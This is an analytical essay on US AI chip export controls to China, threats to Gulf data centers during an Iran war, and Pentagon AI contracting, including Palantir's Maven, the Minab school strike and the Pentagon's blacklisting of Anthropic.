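Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which gives the supplier money and experience. It recommends selling chips to China.

China's chipmakers have advanced. In late 2024, Ang (2024), in *The Biden Administration’s Export Controls at Two*, saw only limited progress toward a domestic supply chain. By December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek was saying that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. That is a real achievement, but DeepSeek was describing chips used to answer users' questions, which is easier to do on weaker chips than training a large model.

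In *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, an article in another magazine critical of US foreign policy, Khalid (2026) cites Huawei's plan to make 7-nanometer chips on a commercial scale in Shenzhen as early as 2026. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, was already a 7-nanometer chip.

It is harder to show that the controls caused the progress. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it kept pushing for one when Washington relaxed the controls. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes an order that all new state-funded data centers use domestic chips, which emerged shortly after the United States had reopened sales. This counts against the argument that selling chips to China will keep it dependent on them. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November that some policymakers felt misled by that argument, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer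 scrutiny* (2026).

The objection is fairly strong against a ban on finished chips alone, which sends customers to Huawei. It is much weaker if chipmaking machines are banned too, because that limits how many chips Huawei can make for those customers, and production now seems to be Huawei's main difficulty.

### What do they cost American companies and allies?

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 ban in April 2025. Castro, the president of ITIF, argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that the current strategy is hurting the United States. But in December 2025, after three years of controls, Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. As long as other customers will buy every chip it can make, losing a Chinese order costs it little. The loss would matter more if their demand fell, or if Huawei used its protected home market to build a large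 export business.

Castro also mentions a report on hundreds of attempts by Chinese military bodies to get advanced Nvidia chips. Many policymakers see these attempts as a reason for tighter controls. The attempts at least suggest that the Chinese military does not consider domestic chips a full substitute.

Allies have less say over the controls than Nvidia does and may get less in return. The January 2025 article is persuasive on this point, because if a government learns that its access to computing depends on Washington's changing opinion of it, it has a reason to look for another supplier, even one with worse chips.

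### Do they make conflict more likely?

China has retaliated economically against the controls. In December 2024, one day after Biden expanded them, it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The rare earth dispute of 2025, which Werner described in the magazine, began over tariffs. But it flared up again that fall after the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it.

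McGuire believes the United States has "escalation dominance" in a trade war, meaning it would have the advantage at each further step. Washington's later decision to suspend the ownership rule for a year as part of the truce doesn't fit that view well. *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, published by CEPA, a think tank outside the restraint camp, also lists exposure to Chinese retaliation over minerals among the controls' drawbacks.

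The more serious worry is a war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. The less China can buy from Taiwan's factories, the less it would lose if a war destroyed them. This effect is probably small, since China still gets many other chips from Taiwan and such a war would hurt it badly in other ways, but stricter controls make the effect larger. The officials' stated aims don't help either, because Beijing can hardly see the controls as defensive if they are also directed at China's broader economy.

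### The Gulf data centers

Controls also affect where AI hardware ends up. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (May 13, 2026) says the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out Huawei equipment to get American chips. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the region on March 1, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets, with G42 one of two non-American companies on it. The author blames Washington for making the sites a "loyalty test" and then using commercial cloud services in the war.

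The second charge explains the strikes better than the first does. Amazon opened its Bahrain cloud region in 2019 and its Emirati one in August 2022, before the chip controls began, so the conditions on chip sales were not why it built those data centers there. The conditions may matter more in any future strikes, because the Revolutionary Guards also published satellite images of Stargate UAE, a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

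Giorgio Cafiero considered another round of war in the magazine on November 30, in *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve for a new round of war*. Data centers need constant electricity, cooling and fast connections abroad, and the Gulf's undersea cables run through two straits where the war has already caused disruption. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs told Responsible Statecraft that an attack on cables and data centers together would do more harm than separate attacks on each. A company that loses a data center normally uses the cables to move its work abroad. Schneider expected weeks or months of poor service but thought a full blackout "rather unlikely".

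Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reported in October that the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had openly threatened to attack these targets if the war escalated sharply again, so the threat is not Responsible Statecraft's speculation.

It is less clear whether this will drive AI investment out of the Gulf. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) thinks Iran tried to make investors hesitate and failed. The magazine's May article has evidence for both views. The developer Pure DC paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion, while Brookfield kept its $20 billion AI partnership in Qatar. Insurance has become much more expensive for everyone.

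## What do its writers say about Pentagon AI spending and the firms that gain from it?

Responsible Statecraft's writers see the Pentagon's AI spending as an extension of the military-industrial complex. They argue that investors and defense tech firms (newer military suppliers, often funded by venture capital) are shaping the policies they profit from. They repeatedly mention Palantir, whose software combines and analyzes data, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons.

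Much of the magazine's reporting comes from industry events, where executives can be surprisingly frank. At the 2024 Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington meeting of technology investors and politicians, a Responsible Statecraft reporter heard speakers call for less regulation of the weapons industry and for fully autonomous weapons. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, argued that Americans would have to accept AI drones making "life and death decisions" because their enemies would use them. These remarks are good evidence of what the industry and its allies want, but finding out what they get requires looking at budgets and contracts.

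### How much money is involved

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons for 2026, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York. The Pentagon is also spending as much as $9 billion on data centers and computing. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the same institute, Ayoub (2026) puts Pentagon spending on new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars. An exact total for AI would be somewhat arbitrary, since AI is now part of many drones, sensors and office programs.

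The first two figures add up to about 2 percent of a $1 trillion Pentagon budget, so AI is still a small part of what the military buys. But the Brennan Center found that Palantir's and Anduril's shares of defense revenue have grown faster than those of most comparable contractors.

One of the largest deals is the Army's August 2025 agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, though actual orders may fall well short of that. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* puts Palantir's contract for Maven, the military's main AI targeting system, at $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its long-term funding, as Brian Hudson explained in *Foreign Policy in Focus*. Govini, which sells AI software for deciding what the military should buy, has a contract worth nearly $1 billion, according to Responsible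 Statecraft's *In Silicon Valley, Hegseth is just one link*.

In August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg issued a memo titled "Funding Palantir". Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that Pentagon officials would not answer some of the questions it raised. Responsible Statecraft had mentioned Feinberg, a billionaire investor with ties to the defense industry, in a 2025 article on appointees' potential conflicts of interest, but did not connect him to Palantir.

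### From venture capital to contracts

The magazine's writers and their colleagues at the Quincy Institute describe a route from private investment to public contracts, starting with venture capital. When interest rates were close to zero and consumer technology was losing its appeal, investors turned to military markets.

A weapons startup can spend years using up its investors' money before it sells much, so it needs the Pentagon to commit early. Raymond and Berkenstock, who support these firms, make the same point in *Mobilize the Modern Defense Industrial Base*, a Hoover Institution paper. They write that startups need conditional contracts more than research money, because the promise of future revenue brings in the next round of investment. This business model puts startups under pressure to win contracts quickly.

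In an article for the magazine that Truthdig republished in May 2025, Nick Cleveland-Stout reported that technology leaders meeting on Capitol Hill had concluded they needed to lobby like Lockheed, one of the large, established arms makers. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes Palantir as already doing much of this by employing lobbyists and former officials and funding academic research. Campaign money can help too. The magazine points to Elon Musk, who gave $200 million toward Trump's election and whose company SpaceX is a military contractor. Musk's case is not typical, since few other executives could give that much.

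Firms also hire former Pentagon officials. Yisroel Brumer, who heads the simulation software company DEFCON AI, once ran the Pentagon office that estimates weapons costs. Former Defense Secretary Mark Esper is a board member and managing partner at Red Cell Partners, DEFCON AI's main venture investor.

People also move from the tech industry into government roles. Jacob Helberg, who organized the 2024 forum, was advising Palantir while serving on a congressional commission on US–China relations. Critics said he stood to gain if those relations worsened, which he strenuously denied. In 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as advisers, including Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. It has since added a second group, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*.

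Think tanks are the least direct part of the route. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a Quincy Institute paper (Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, 2025), describes a public database of money that foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors gave to the top 50 American think tanks over five years. The database also scores each think tank on how openly it reports its funding. A contractor's donation could make a think tank more likely to recommend buying that contractor's products, or the contractor may be funding researchers who already agree with it.

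Public records can establish most of the facts here, including who invested, donated, changed jobs or won a contract, but they rarely show that one led to another. A firm that hires a former official and then wins a contract may have bought influence, learned how to write a better bid or had the best product. An official overruling the Pentagon's own evaluators to help a favored firm would be stronger evidence of influence, but the magazine's articles on the 2024 forum, the appointees and the investors don't report such a case.

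At a Minnesota trade event in 2025, executives cited Palantir as a firm that had succeeded without government direction. A Responsible Statecraft writer replied that the company had relied on seed funding, privileged contracts and engineers working inside CIA offices, which would mean the government helped build a company that now lobbies it.

The historian Michael Brenes and William Hartung, a Quincy researcher who studies the arms industry, have complained that defense startups work with little oversight. The startups do not have to report how they use the money they receive, according to NSI's *Emerging Military Technologies* (2024), a summary of a talk by Brenes and Hartung. Such reports would help outsiders check whether the money bought what the Pentagon wanted.

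### An Anduril executive at the Army

Trump nominated Michael Obadal, a retired officer and a senior director at Anduril, to be under secretary of the Army, the Army's second-highest civilian job. In March 2025, Responsible Statecraft's *Another weapons industry exec brought into Trump's Pentagon* called this a direct conflict of interest, because Anduril had many military contracts and Obadal would help manage the Army's budget. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office put that budget at $186 billion, with more than 100,000 contracts a year, in *Warren Demands Army Under Secretary Nominee Divest Stock Holdings in Anduril* (2025).

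The Intercept's *Trump Army Appointee Should Sell His Anduril Stock, Sen. Warren Demands* (2025) reports that the nominee, Obadal, planned to keep his Anduril stock, which his ethics agreement valued at between $250,000 and $500,000. Hartung told The Intercept (2025) that this was "the very definition of a conflict of interest".

Obadal later backed down and promised in August 2025 to give up all equity in Anduril, and the Senate confirmed the appointment the next month by 51 to 47, according to Minadeo (2025), in *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks*. The records show a real financial conflict that was removed before Obadal took office, but they do not show Obadal steering any contract to Anduril. Selling the stock removed the measurable part of the conflict, though loyalty to old colleagues or the hope of a job afterward could still affect an official's decisions.

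### Do the weapons work?

The Quincy Institute's most detailed technical doubts appear in its June 2024 paper on private finance and warfare. In it, Brenes and Hartung compared Replicator, the Biden administration's plan to build swarms of fairly cheap high-tech weapons, to earlier "miracle weapons" that did not revolutionize war as promised, such as the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam and the drones of the war on terror. The comparison is a good reason for caution, but it can't show whether a particular new drone works.

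In November 2025, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in tests at Eglin Air Force Base, one of them after falling about 8,000 feet. DroneXL (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, also reported that the Pentagon announced a $50 million order for more Altius drones the same day. Officials must have settled the order well before the crashes, so the timing, though it looks terrible, doesn't show that they ignored the results.

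Anduril called the recent crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said it deliberately pushes prototypes to their limits, The Defense Post reported. That is a reasonable answer about test flights, but a poor one to the other problem DroneXL described, that Anduril drones failed against Russian electronic warfare.

Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, would go further and do some of the testing in combat. At the 2026 Hill and Valley Forum, he said the military should be fielding 154 variants of a cheap attack drone called LUCAS in Iran to find the ten that work best. This makes some sense for disposable drones aimed at a radar station, but much less where a failed weapon could hit the wrong building.

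### Maven and the Minab school

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to bring AI to the armed forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir replaced it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The system combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, identifies possible targets and recommends weapons to strike them. According to Hudson, it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the 2026 Iran war.

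*Iran is real, but defense techies still prefer war gaming China*, a report on the spring 2026 forum, is Responsible Statecraft's most useful article on this subject. Cleveland-Stout, who took its photograph, probably wrote it. The author explains that Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which helped rank targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The legal drafts are arguably the more worrying use, because a lawyer who receives a finished argument may only look for mistakes in it instead of asking whether the strike is lawful, as they would have to if they started from a blank page.

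On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of young children. The magazine's figure of 180 children appears too high, since other counts put the total dead, including adults, at 168 to 175. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that American investigators found the United States responsible.

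The magazine reported that 166 members of Congress had signed letters asking whether the military had used AI in the strike. It did not blame AI, and the evidence at the time supported little more than raising the question.

Later accounts disagree. Developments Today says that Maven generated the target from a database that nobody had updated, although satellite images from 2013 to 2016 showed a new wall between the school and a nearby naval base. But sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the base would have been on a target list built up over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. They were describing the usual procedure, so their account is weaker evidence of what the reviewers did at Minab.

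*Outlook India* reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. *Newsweek* wrote in November that press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

If the error was in an old database, Palantir may be right that Maven worked as designed. But software that works as designed can still pass along a wrong entry faster than people can check it. According to Vision of Humanity, the geographer Craig Jones calls this "decision compression" and says targeting now runs "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Some of those targets had probably been on lists for years, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent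 on each. A supporter of military AI could also argue that software comparing the target list with recent images might have detected the wall.

Faster targeting could also make wars escalate more quickly. If two countries both rely on systems that find targets in seconds, each has less time to work out whether a strange radar signal is an attack, and more reason to fire first. The Iran war is weak evidence for this, because American and Israeli leaders had decided to attack before the bombing began. It is better evidence of how AI changes a war that governments have already chosen to fight.

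### The blacklisting of Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The two sides disagreed when the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Brianna Rosen of Oxford writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a six-month move away from Anthropic's products. In letters dated March 3, 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to Quartz (2026), it had never applied that label to an American company, and the two laws it used were written to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries.

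The magazine's forum article covered the dispute mainly through other firms' reactions. One executive called the blacklisting "ridiculous". A venture investor said companies were keeping their criticism quiet to protect their "honeymoon" with the Trump administration, which controls contracts for projects such as the Golden Dome missile shield. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, sided with the government and warned that the country's character would change "the moment the government accedes to the demands of tech".

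The coverage leaves out the word "domestic" when describing Anthropic's limit on surveillance, which makes the limit sound broader than it was. Neither that limit nor the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons kept Claude out of the Iran war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also describes Central Command using Claude through Maven. The weapons ban still lets an AI system help choose targets, as long as a person approves each strike. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

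The dispute is some evidence against the idea that technology firms control the Pentagon, because the Pentagon punished a major supplier and other suppliers kept quiet. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, think the Pentagon won the immediate fight, since its deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control. They still object to how much the military depends on Silicon Valley. The magazine's writers can likewise oppose the blacklisting and also think that Congress, not a company's terms of use, should decide when the military may use AI to kill people or watch Americans.

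It is less clear whether the Pentagon has managed without Claude. In October 2026 Sankar said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Two weeks later Toh and Mullins doubted that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite on its struggle to remove Claude date from March, so those reports don't directly contradict Sankar. Palantir has an interest in telling customers that the change went smoothly.

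### Would newer firms be cheaper, and does China leave a choice?

Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey told CNBC that the United States could be better defended on perhaps half of its $1 trillion defense budget if it stopped buying the "wrong things". Hartung and a co-author discussed this claim in The Nation (2026) and questioned whether the newer firms can produce better systems for less money.

Whether a disposable drone is cheaper than a reusable aircraft depends partly on how many missions the aircraft survives. A hypothetical $20 million aircraft that flies 1,000 missions costs $20,000 a mission before fuel and crew, which is less than a $50,000 drone that works once. If an enemy shoots the aircraft down on its tenth mission, it costs $2 million a mission, and the drone is far cheaper. The magazine's article on the investors compares disposable weapons to fast fashion because the buyer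 has to keep replacing them. That warning is fair for a war against an enemy with weak air defenses, but it is a poor guide to a war against China.

The same article makes a better argument about the business model. Newer firms want to design weapons with their own money and then sell them, much as Apple sells laptops. This has the advantage of moving the risk of a failed design from taxpayers to investors. But Apple has millions of customers, while the weapons firms have only the Pentagon to sell to at home. Executives at the Minnesota event therefore wanted to design weapons for export from the start and to loosen the rules on selling them abroad. For anyone who favors restraint, the drawback is that cheaper American weapons would then mean more weapons elsewhere. The argument is weaker for software companies such as Palantir, which can also sell to ordinary businesses.

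Defenders also say the United States cannot wait. Sankar has called for a "defense Reformation" of how the government buys weapons, and Anduril published 7,000 words on the policies it wants changed, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Both cite China as the reason to move quickly, as AI companies do when they argue against regulation. The sales motive is plain, but buyers also have their own reasons. The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly small drones can change a battlefield, and some people at the 2026 forum drew the same lesson from Iran's cheap Shahed drones.

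None of the forum's 25 sessions covered the war in Iran, and the magazine's writer mocked it for preferring an imaginary war with China to a real one. This is a good point about the industry's priorities, but it doesn't answer the claim that China is arming. One weapons company founder at the forum came closer to the magazine's own view of the Iran war, complaining that sending American munitions to the Middle East "undercuts deterrence in the Pacific". The United States and Israel had already used more than 11,000 munitions in the war.
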